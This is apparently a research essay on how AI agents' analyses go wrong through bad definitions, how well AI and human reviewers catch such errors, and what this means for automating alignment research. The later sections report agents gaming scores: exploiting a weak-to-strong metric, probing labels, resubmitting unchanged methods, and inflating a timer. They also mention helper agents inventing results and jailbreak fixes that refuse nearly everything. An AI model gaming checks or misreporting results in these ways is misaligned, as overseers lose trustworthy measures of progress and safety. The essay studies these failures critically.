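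Gao and Xiao applied the process to ten papers from a management journal. The judging agent rated 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The table shows how many of the resulting specifications gave an effect in the published direction, and how many were also statistically significant. Papers D and F each have two results.

| Paper | Published direction | Also significant | Main issue |
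|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Control variables and definition of the outcome |
| B | 72% | 9% | Significance test |
| C | 95% | 3% | Significance test |
| D | 99% and 40% | 78% and 7% | Subsample selected after treatment |
| E | 22% | 0% | Already-treated units used for comparison |
| F | 100% and 68% | 67% and 20% | Form of the treatment variable in the second analysis |
| G | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and significance test |
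| H | 77% | 0% | Significance test |
| I | 64% | 10% | Adjustment for an existing trend |
| J | 93% | 47% | Apparent effect before treatment |

Paper A's result depended heavily on the definition of its outcome. It was significant in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition, but in only 2% of those that used the alternative. In most of the other papers, the main issue was the significance test, the sample or the comparison group. Five of the ten papers also made a specific claim of robustness that their own data did not support.

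Results can mislead even when most specifications agree. In paper J, 91 specifications gave a significant result, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the treatment could have had one.

The reviewing agents found five errors serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones. Two programs would have produced plausible numbers from flawed tests. One labelled an invalid procedure as a randomization test. In the other, the real effect had contaminated a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none.

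Gao and Xiao say that this AI cross-examination found the substantive errors before people reviewed the same material. That is good evidence that AI review can save people work, but not that people would have missed the errors, because the AI review came first.

The process cost $28 to $96 per paper. Its false-alarm rate is unknown. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that it cannot establish the construct validity of a paper's original measures. It can compare only the alternatives that the available data allow.

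### What gets past a reviewer?

Suppose 30 of 100 analyses are wrong. A reviewer with a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 18 of the wrong analyses and 7 of the 70 correct ones. The user accepts the other 75, 12 of which are wrong.

A second reviewer with the same detection rate, whose misses were independent of the first's, would catch 60% of those 12 and leave about 5. If the second reviewer missed the same errors as the first, all 12 would remain. The table also applies Luo and colleagues' rates for misused metrics to the same 100 analyses.

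| Review | Wrong analyses flagged | Correct analyses flagged | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| One reviewer, 60% detection and 10% false alarms | 18 | 7 | 12 of 75 (16%) |
| Two such reviewers, fully independent | 25.2 | 13.3 | 4.8 of 61.5 (8%) |
| Luo and colleagues, paper alone | 12.6 | 30.8 | 17.4 of 56.6 (31%) |
| Luo and colleagues, with code and logs | 22.8 | 20.3 | 7.2 of 56.9 (13%) |

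Reviewing the paper alone does more harm than good. The accepted analyses are no more reliable than before, and the user has sent back about 31 correct ones. Adding the code and logs makes the review worthwhile, but nearly half of the flagged analyses are actually correct, so somebody has to check the flags.

### Do different models miss the same errors?

Real reviewers are neither fully independent nor identical. If each of two reviewers misses a share m of the wrong analyses, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

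m² + r × m × (1 − m).

Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 among six reviewer setups in astrophysics. If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrong analyses (m = 0.4), correlations in this range would mean that both miss between 6.2 and 8.7 of the 30 wrong analyses on average, compared with 4.8 for independent reviewers and 12 for identical ones.

Using models from different companies catches more errors than using one model, but some errors get past all of them. Nguyen and colleagues ran one review system on models from six companies. The best model caught 71.6% of the planted errors, and all six together caught 83.3%. If their misses had been independent, the six together would have missed less than 1% of the errors. They missed 16.7%, so some errors seem to be hard for every model.

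Running the same model again has had mixed results. Litvak ran each general-purpose model three times and found no additional errors. In SPOT, four attempts raised o3's score from 18.4% to 37.8%, perhaps because its individual attempts were unreliable.

A different procedure can also reduce the overlap in the errors that two reviewers catch. Skepthical and Claude Code both use Claude Opus 4.7, although Skepthical also uses models from other companies. The correlation between their detections was 0.27 overall and about 0.04 for numerical and citation errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found that a reviewer that catches one error in a paper is not much more likely to catch another, so a long list of valid complaints is little reassurance that the definition is right.

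Combining AI reviewers catches more errors, but it also produces more comments that someone has to sort through. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates.

None of these correlations comes from a test of wrong definitions alone. Shared blind spots could be worse for wrong definitions, because models often choose the same measure, as when 34 of 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares. Gao and Xiao's results also suggest that using a second company's model helps but isn't conclusive. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated their whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For paper I, it never proposed the adjustment for an existing trend, so 46% of its specifications supported the published result, compared with 10% in the original review. Gao and Xiao recommend combining the lists of forks from several models.

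### Do models favour their own work?

Models seem to favour their own work, though it is unclear how much this affects error detection. In Epoch AI's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability does not reduce this bias and can make it worse. The Claude auditor used by Bertran and colleagues also rejected far fewer of Claude's analyses than of Qwen's, but this may be because Claude's were better.

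A fairer test would take analyses by two models, all with known errors, and have each model review both sets. If each model missed more errors in its own analyses than the other model did, differences in quality could not explain the result.

Hiding who wrote an analysis might reduce an AI reviewer's favouritism, but it would not remove a misunderstanding that the author and reviewer share. A reviewer that also interprets "stay" as the time between first and last appearance would have no basis for flagging code that computes that span.

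## How well do human reviewers catch them, and what do they need to see?

Human reviewers miss most errors in an analysis, even when they have the code, the data and most of a day to check it. In the largest experiment, the average team of researchers missed about 85% of the known errors in a published social science paper. The experiments on human reviewers mix wrong definitions with other errors, so none measured the detection rate for wrong definitions alone. To catch a wrong definition, a reviewer needs the original question, the code and some of the raw data, because a written summary often leaves out the choice that went wrong.

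### Teams with and without AI

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received a published paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and propose two extra checks of the findings. Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without looking at the paper, code or data themselves.

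| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed (approximate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |

The percentages in the last row follow from the overall average of 84.6% and the adjusted differences between the groups. Every team knew it was supposed to find errors, so the human-only teams' 78% did not result from misplaced trust in the paper. However, seven hours may be too short for a thorough check, and nobody earned more for finding additional errors.

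A major error was one that could in theory affect the paper's claims. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), describes some that were wrong definitions. One paper on terrorism used data that covered only members of the European Union, but recorded zero attacks for some countries in the years before they joined. This is the same error as the missing month in the leaderboard example. Another paper, on housing discrimination, had a variable for people "of color" that was zero for people recorded as "other" as well as for people recorded as white. Both papers had appeared in leading journals, so their peer reviewers had presumably missed these errors too.

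Human-only teams found more major errors than AI-assisted teams, but they may not be better at catching wrong definitions. The two groups found almost exactly the same number of data-preparation errors, which include wrong variable definitions and sample restrictions. The estimated difference is imprecise, with a margin of about half an error per team either way. The human-only teams did better mainly at finding errors in the regressions and numbers that differed between the code and the paper.

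It is also unclear whether relying on ChatGPT caused the AI-assisted teams to miss major errors. In the 2025 version, the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors, which suggested over-reliance. In the 2026 version, which counts the errors differently, the teams that used it less found fewer. The AI-led results are mostly of historical interest because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but this doesn't affect the human-only results.

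### Expected results and missed errors

People are slightly less likely to notice an error that produces the result they expected. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants read that six teaching programmes had raised test scores, then analysed data from an invented trial of a similar programme. The data file coded missing test scores as 99, and its data dictionary explained this. The true effect was about zero, but an applicant who treated 99 as a real score would find either a clear benefit or a clear harm, depending on the version of the file.

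Among applicants who had shown they could run a regression, only 7.8% noticed the problem when the error produced the expected benefit. An unexpected harm raised detection by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms (p = 0.051). Applicants with better coding skills noticed the problem more often but showed no sign of being less influenced by the result.

This modestly supports checking the definition before looking at the result, but the applicants were checking their own work, and every group saw a result. More than 90% missed the problem either way, so looking up what 99 meant would have helped far more than hiding the result.

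Over-reliance on AI is easier to see in general question answering. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

### Reviewers who do not read code

Many people who use data agents cannot read the code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language descriptions of eight AI analyses. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the best reviewers earned a bonus. Even so, participants did not catch any of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions.

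Several of these flaws were wrong definitions. One question asked what drives sales growth that lasts for several weeks, but the AI compared sales with other factors in the same week, much like checking single rows for "sustained" delinquency. Another question asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed the second flaw. When Virk and Liu showed the analysis as separate steps to a new group, eight of nine noticed it.

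The participants found it harder to notice what the AI had left out. Most did not object when an analysis of sales peaks ignored the season, although marketers know that seasons matter. A wrong definition is often an omission of this kind, such as a missing filter or a comparison the agent never made.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. Ninety people who work with data rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong, two of them because the analysis had left out a filter. One of those two gave email's share of visits among people aged 45 to 70, but the number covered all ages. The other two wrong statements misreported a correct result. One group of 30 saw only the statements, the second saw them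 with the code and its output, and the third saw them with a short list of the steps behind each number.

| Average rating | Statement only | With code | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Four wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements had no way to tell which were wrong. Seeing code made people more doubtful, but their average rating of the wrong statements was still neutral. About half of this group had little or no coding experience, so experts might do better. The interface marked the errors in red, so the −2.17 shows that people believe a specific, visible warning, and it is not a fair measure of what they can find by reading the steps. Such a warning is useful only if something else has already found the error.

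### Four views of the same analysis

No experiment has given people all four of the usual views of one analysis: the written conclusion, the tables, the code, and the raw rows with the full run log (a record of everything the agent ran). The comparison below therefore draws on both the experiments and the errors described in earlier sections.

| View | What a reviewer can find | What stays hidden |
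|---|---|---|
| Written conclusion | A wrong definition that the text states openly | Unstated filters, cut-offs and treatment of gaps |
| Tables | Impossible values, and totals that differ from a known figure | A wrong measure with plausible values |
| Code | Formulas, filters and boundaries | Data that do not mean what their labels suggest |
| Raw rows and run log | Gaps, special codes and abandoned analyses | Outside rules, uncollected records and the asker's purpose |

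Reviewers are least able to catch these errors when they see only the written conclusion. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) attributes failed attempts to reproduce a result to unstated choices about how to treat missing values, restrict the sample and change variables. The same choices can make a definition wrong.

Tables help when a wrong definition produces odd values, such as tool calls that seem to last 25 days, or when the reviewer knows what a total should be. Without the published number of eyes, a reviewer of the clinical study could have found the boundary error only in the code. A table of the leaderboard results would list 12 months for both model A and model B, so model B's figure would not stand out.

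A reviewer can see from the formula in the code that it subtracts the first month from the last. But code that handles a column correctly can still rest on a wrong assumption about what the column means. In the mail-voting study, the adoption dates were almost all right, but a reviewer could not have learned from the code that other counties had begun mailing ballots to everyone. Likewise, a line that averages test scores looks fine to anyone who has not seen the 99s in the data.

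Raw rows can reveal the 99s or a month with no snapshot, and the run log can reveal analyses that the agent tried but left out of its report. AI reviewers also did much better with code and logs than with the paper alone. But a company's definition of a "reportable" transaction may appear nowhere in the data or the log. Access alone is also not enough, since the human-only teams had the data and code and still missed most of the known errors.

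People who find errors often combine several views of the analysis. An early study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), recorded 52 attempts to check AI analyses. Some analysts began by looking at what the AI had done, while others first checked whether the data made sense. One analyst noticed a problem in the code and then confirmed it in the resulting data.

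### A review procedure

A reviewer who reads the agent's report first can easily adopt its definition without noticing, so the procedure below starts with the question and ends with the report. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence from experiments with people |
|---|---|
| 1. State the estimand in your own words before opening the analysis | Untested |
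| 2. Write your own definition and compare it with the one in the code | Seeing code helps; writing a definition first is untested |
| 3. Trace three cases from the raw rows to the final number, one of them awkward | Untested, though analysts do move between code and data |
| 4. Ask which rival definition would change the conclusion | Mixed results for similar prompts |
| 5. Read the report last | Indirect support from Ferman and Finamor |

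Stating the estimand is different from summarising the analysis, because a person can restate a method perfectly without asking whether it fits the question. Virk and Liu asked participants to restate the AI's method before looking for flaws, and the participants still missed many. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) describes earlier research in which more experienced analysts seemed to make more effort to form expectations about the data and check them. This offers some encouragement for starting from one's own expectations, but a correlation with experience does not show that the habit improves detection.

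One of the three traced cases has to be awkward because ordinary cases often give the same answer under every definition. Suppose 10% of the models on a large leaderboard left and came back. Three models chosen at random would include at least one of these only 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A reviewer should pick the awkward case deliberately, for example one with a gap or a value on a boundary. In the World Bank task, tracing a single student with a score of 99 would probably have exposed the error.

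The evidence for the fourth step is the most discouraging. When Virk and Liu listed two alternatives for each step of an analysis, participants found more flaws on four tasks but fewer on three. On the pricing question, only four of nine noticed the flaw, compared with eight of nine who saw the steps without alternatives. Many of the alternatives were technical, such as a different prediction method, and participants struggled to judge them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, people who received what-if prompts accepted faulty drafts most often, and people who examined assumptions did so least often. A long list of alternatives may therefore do more harm than good. It seems better to pick one or two rival definitions that the asker would understand and compute the answer under each.

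### Reviewing the leaderboard answer

Suppose a manager wants to know whether models usually stay on the leaderboard for at least half a year. An agent answers that they stay for 9.75 months on average.

1. Before opening the analysis, the reviewer writes: "For each model, the longest time it remained on the list without dropping off, averaged over the models."
2. The reviewer turns this into a definition, the longest unbroken run of monthly snapshots. The agent's code computes the first-to-last span instead. The formulas differ, but they could still give the same answer on this data.
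3. The reviewer traces C, A and B through the raw rows. Both formulas give 6 for C and 12 for A. B, the awkward case, appears in months 1, 2, 11 and 12. The code gives it 12 months, but its longest unbroken stay was 2.
4. The reviewer computes the rivals. The mean longest run is 5.25 months, which changes the manager's answer from yes to no. Counting all the months in which a model was present gives 6.75, which changes it back to yes. The span is wrong for this question, but the manager still has to decide whether a model that comes and goes counts as staying.
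5. Only now does the reviewer read the report. It may contain a good reason for the agent's choice, such as a later message in which the manager asked for the time between first and last appearance. Without such a reason, a plausible average and a well-written explanation should not change the verdict.

If the reviewer had traced only A and C, they would have found no difference between the formulas in the third step. The question would still have come up in the second step, which is one reason to do both. A reviewer who cannot read code could ask for the formula in words and work out B's answer by hand.

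### Does a full review cost as much as the analysis?

If checking an analysis takes as long as doing it, there is little point in handing it to an agent. Whether this is true depends mainly on the length of the task. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's output, at a cost of $86. The paper estimates the total time for trying a model once and fixing its failures as

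M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the output is good enough, and H is the time a person needs to do the task. Using the model saves time when this total is less than H, which means that w must be greater than (M + R) / H.

For the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), H ranges from an estimated 2 to 12 hours, while agents spent a median of 7 to 12 minutes on them. If the agent takes 10 minutes and the review takes 109, using the agent on a two-hour task saves time only if it succeeds more than 99% of the time. For a 12-hour task, a 17% success rate is enough. These times come from different kinds of work, so the percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that the objection holds for short analyses and not for long ones.

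The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad output. A wrong definition that the reviewer misses adds nothing to the total, even though it may do the most harm, so a quick review can look efficient because it finds few errors.

Thorough checking takes longer. Human-only teams in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues took 82 minutes on average to reproduce the selected results, and those that found a major error took 111 minutes to find the first one. Reproducing a study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals. Nobody has timed the five-step procedure, but it should take less time and money because reviewers follow three cases instead of rerunning everything, and they can reuse the definition from the second step for similar questions.

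People may not have time for every review, even when each one is worthwhile. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes teams that used Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot to produce empirical papers to a deadline. The teams generated work faster than they could evaluate it together.

One option is to review only a sample of analyses. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes skipping review for a type of task only after about 3/q audits in a row without an error, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. For an error rate of 5%, that is 60 audits. This number assumes that audits catch every error. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong analyses, it takes about 120 clean audits to support the claim that the error rate is no higher than 5%.

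## What do these errors mean for automating alignment research?

Alignment research is especially prone to wrong definitions because concepts such as deception have no agreed measure. AI agents can already improve an alignment score that people have chosen, sometimes more than human researchers have, but they do much worse when they have to choose the measure themselves. A developer who relied on such work could conclude that a dangerous model is safe, even if no person or agent meant to mislead.

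### Concepts without an agreed measure

For most of the errors described so far, a reviewer could find the right definition in a source such as a regulator's rule or an earlier paper. Alignment researchers often have no such source. "Deception", for example, can mean lying under pressure or following an instruction to lie. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) treats these as different mechanisms and notes that a fix for one may not work for the other. A study that tested only whether a model lies when instructed to could report that the model had become honest while it still lied under pressure.

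Researchers also can't directly test whether an advanced model would cause serious harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely give a model the opportunity just to see what it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much the results reveal about the model's behaviour in other situations.

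### 44 unfinished test runs

Suppose an agent has to measure how often a model deceives its users. It runs 200 tests, and 44 of them hit a length limit before the model finishes. Deception appears in 39 of the other 156.

| Treatment of the 44 unfinished runs | Calculation | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as honest | 39 / 200 | 19.5% |
| Exclude them | 39 / 156 | 25.0% |
| Count them as deceptive | 83 / 200 | 41.5% |

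The first result is an easy mistake, because a program that writes 1 when it finds deception and 0 otherwise will produce it. Excluding the unfinished runs is better, but it assumes they would have turned out like the rest. If the model mostly deceives people late in long tasks, 25% is too low. Without assuming anything about the unfinished runs, the agent can say only that the rate in these tests lies between 19.5% and 41.5%.

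Running 2,000 tests would shrink the usual margin of error, but if the proportions stayed the same, this range would still be 22 points wide. To narrow it, the agent needs to rerun the 44 tests with a higher limit. If 20 of them then showed deception, the rate would be 59 out of 200, or 29.5%, which neither of the first two rules would have given.

The mistake can also make a useless training method look effective. Suppose the model writes longer answers after further training. Now 80 of the 200 runs hit the limit, and 30 of the other 120 show deception. The rate among finished runs is still 25%, but an agent that counts unfinished runs as honest will report a fall from 19.5% to 15%. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI had a similar problem.

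### A more careful measurement

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it can take to design a sound measure. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A reward-seeking model aims to do what it believes the grader rewards, rather than what its developers intend. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both motives lead to the same actions, so researchers cannot infer the motive from a high score.

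The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. In one example, a model followed the users' preference because it thought graders would reward this. The researchers did not simply tell the model in a prompt what the grader wanted, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable measure, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it.

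They instead took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

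| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The measure needs both of the opposite beliefs because comparing the two copies removes the effect that both sets of documents share. In the early version, both sets reduced broken promises well below their original level, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. A researcher with only the first set might have concluded that the model becomes more honest when it thinks the grader rewards finishing the task.

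Højmark and colleagues also tested the measure on a model they expected to score high, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. In a check on o3, the gap between conflicting preferences of users and developers changed little during training. Better absorption of documents is therefore unlikely to be the only reason later versions respond more to the grader.

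The upward trend varied between tests, and the researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting. Their measure does not show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Agents that had to choose their own measures

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do research without a ready-made score. This is the Princeton study mentioned earlier, in which the agents settled on hypotheses too early. In its "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and people who wrote that paper grade the result. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

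The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). This matters for alignment because a persona can affect whether a model cheats or acts without permission. The second was how to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model for data in tables, becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old.

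The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional computing credits and web access, and it could send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for clearer writing.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines without help. But the graders rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.

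Several of the graders' criticisms concerned measurement. In the persona study, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by the share of the model's words that appeared on a list for that trait. The grader called this measure "weak and potentially circular". A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more cheerful words, so the score can rise even if little else about its persona has changed.

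The agent had also picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and the grader noted that the agent's results did not extend to a set of ten. The agent then failed to produce harmful behaviour in the models it trained. The grader thought this was largely because the agent's training sets were small and homemade. If so, the failure is weak evidence about how traits affect harmful behaviour.

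In the detector study, the agent mostly tested its detectors on artificial changes to the data. The detector it recommended scored 0.76 on these but only 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also described the rule that triggers an alarm in two different ways, and the grader could not tell which version produced a table of results. Its main conclusion was also too strong. After several signals from inside the model failed, the agent concluded that no such signal could work.

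These faults appear to be honest mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents dropped appealing claims that their experiments contradicted. Helper agents did invent or misrepresent results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

The AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. One asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity rather than topic, and noted that the traits were hand-picked. However, these criticisms were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, so a wrong definition can survive after a reviewer has caught it. The study can't show how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

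The results from Kirgis and colleagues are good evidence about two attempts by Opus 4.8, but a weak basis for predicting what the newest models can do. The sample is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in this kind of research. A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, although that agent did find and use a dataset with real changes.

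### Agents with a score to improve

Agents do much better when people give them a score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

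where "student" is the strong model's accuracy after this training, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the accuracy that the strong model reaches with correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000.

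The agents also found ways to raise the score without answering the research question, none of which the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Both tricks bypass the weak teacher, so the score no longer measures what a strong model can learn from it. Agents also tried many random starting points and kept the best one. They worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

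The researchers used a dataset of chat preferences for the main result because it was harder to game, and tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code. The best method worked on both, while the other failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not applied the method well, but the 0.97 result did not carry over automatically.

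### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues extended this approach to ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for small open models, trying to improve three to five benchmark scores at once for each failure. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed, then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method can't score well by improving only some of them. For example, if a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero.

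The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with sycophancy the lowest and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) the highest. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods mostly beat it on Petri as well, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to test another. They outscored the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure.

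The choice of benchmarks matters because a method that works on one can fail on others that test for the same problem. In further experiments, agents worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the data a model reads), and their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On three other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 69.4%, 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the last one.

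The researchers did the same with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. They rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted methods closed 28.6%. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. The most extreme model resisted jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything, and it complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

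In its summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic writes that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". But the study counted a method as "preserving capability" unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but probably not all ten. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the capability check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

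A higher leaderboard score did not always mean safer behaviour either. On a scale of 1 to 10 where lower is safer, Petri rated deception at 7.5 for the untrained model, 5.4 for a method from the middle of the leaderboard, and 5.7 for the winner. The researchers made this comparison for only two failures, so it's unclear how common the pattern is.

Attempts to cheat were rare. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The refusal problem differs from cheating because an agent can follow every rule and still get a high score for the wrong behaviour.

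### How much of a gain is real?

An audit can sometimes separate a real improvement from a change in what the score measures. In one test, Claude Fable 5 tried to beat the speed record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The timer it worked with showed a 22.0% improvement. People then examined its best run and measured the effects of the changes separately.

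| Stage of the best run | Time in seconds | Real speedup? |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1.978 | – |
| Starting with smaller images, and other legitimate changes | 1.828 | Yes |
| Also preparing data before the timer starts | 1.766 | No |
| Also selecting faster machines | 1.726 | No |

The legitimate changes beat the record by 7.6%, a real advance that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not achieve. These changes account for about 60% of the total saving in the table, and the rest comes from changing what the timer measured.

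Fable listed the early data preparation among its techniques, so it may have considered this a fair reading of "training time". But it called its search for fast machines a lottery and described only other changes as "genuine". The audit could separate the two kinds of change because everyone agrees on what a second is and the original program had timed the data preparation. If a deception score had fallen by 22% instead, an auditor would first have to decide what counts as deception.

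### Can honest mistakes make a safety case wrong?

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to judge whether the next generation is safe. They argue that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety case even if no agent is trying to undermine the research.

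Automated alignment research could go wrong in two ways. Individual studies may contain errors that reviewers don't notice. Or each study may be sound within its stated uncertainty, but someone may combine the studies as if they were independent when they share assumptions.

A made-up example shows how much the second problem can matter. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a deceptive model. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all five share a wrong definition that hides the deception completely. The chance that all of them miss it becomes

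0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.1,

or about 1 in 10. Fifty more tests with the same definition would leave the risk at 10%, although the safety case would look far stronger.

The jailbreak results show that separate measures can share a flaw. HarmBench and StrongREJECT both gave high scores to models that refused too much. A safety case that treated those scores as independent evidence of good judgement would be overconfident, although nobody had cheated. The persona study shows that an agent can choose a doubtful measure without any sign of bad intent. Earlier experiments found that different AI models tend to miss some of the same errors.

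So the claim is plausible, and there is evidence for each of its parts. But none of these studies examined a complete safety case, so they can't show how often honest mistakes would change its conclusion. Developers can also reduce the risk by choosing tests that are substantively different from one another.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch than human ones. Training that rewards human approval tends to leave the errors that people don't notice. Copies of one model share their training, and agents can produce more research than people can read. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. This last example is less convincing because a leftover file name also revealed the answer in one of the gene-data tests described earlier.

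In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such errors. In alignment, a developer might release a dangerous model before the correction arrives.

### Three replies

One reply is that researchers can check results on some alignment problems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the difficulty of evaluating alignment research may be a barrier to automating it. He is more optimistic about work that people can check through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, and suggests using this work to help automate the rest safely. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own study, which uses a benchmark rather than a fallible person's judgment to determine whether a fix works.

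This reply is partly right. The benchmarks let people compare hundreds of methods by the same standard, and people could focus on checking a few definitions thoroughly. But people had chosen the benchmarks, and any mistake in that choice would affect every method. A proof has the same limit, since it can show that a system meets a definition of honesty but not that the definition is a good one.

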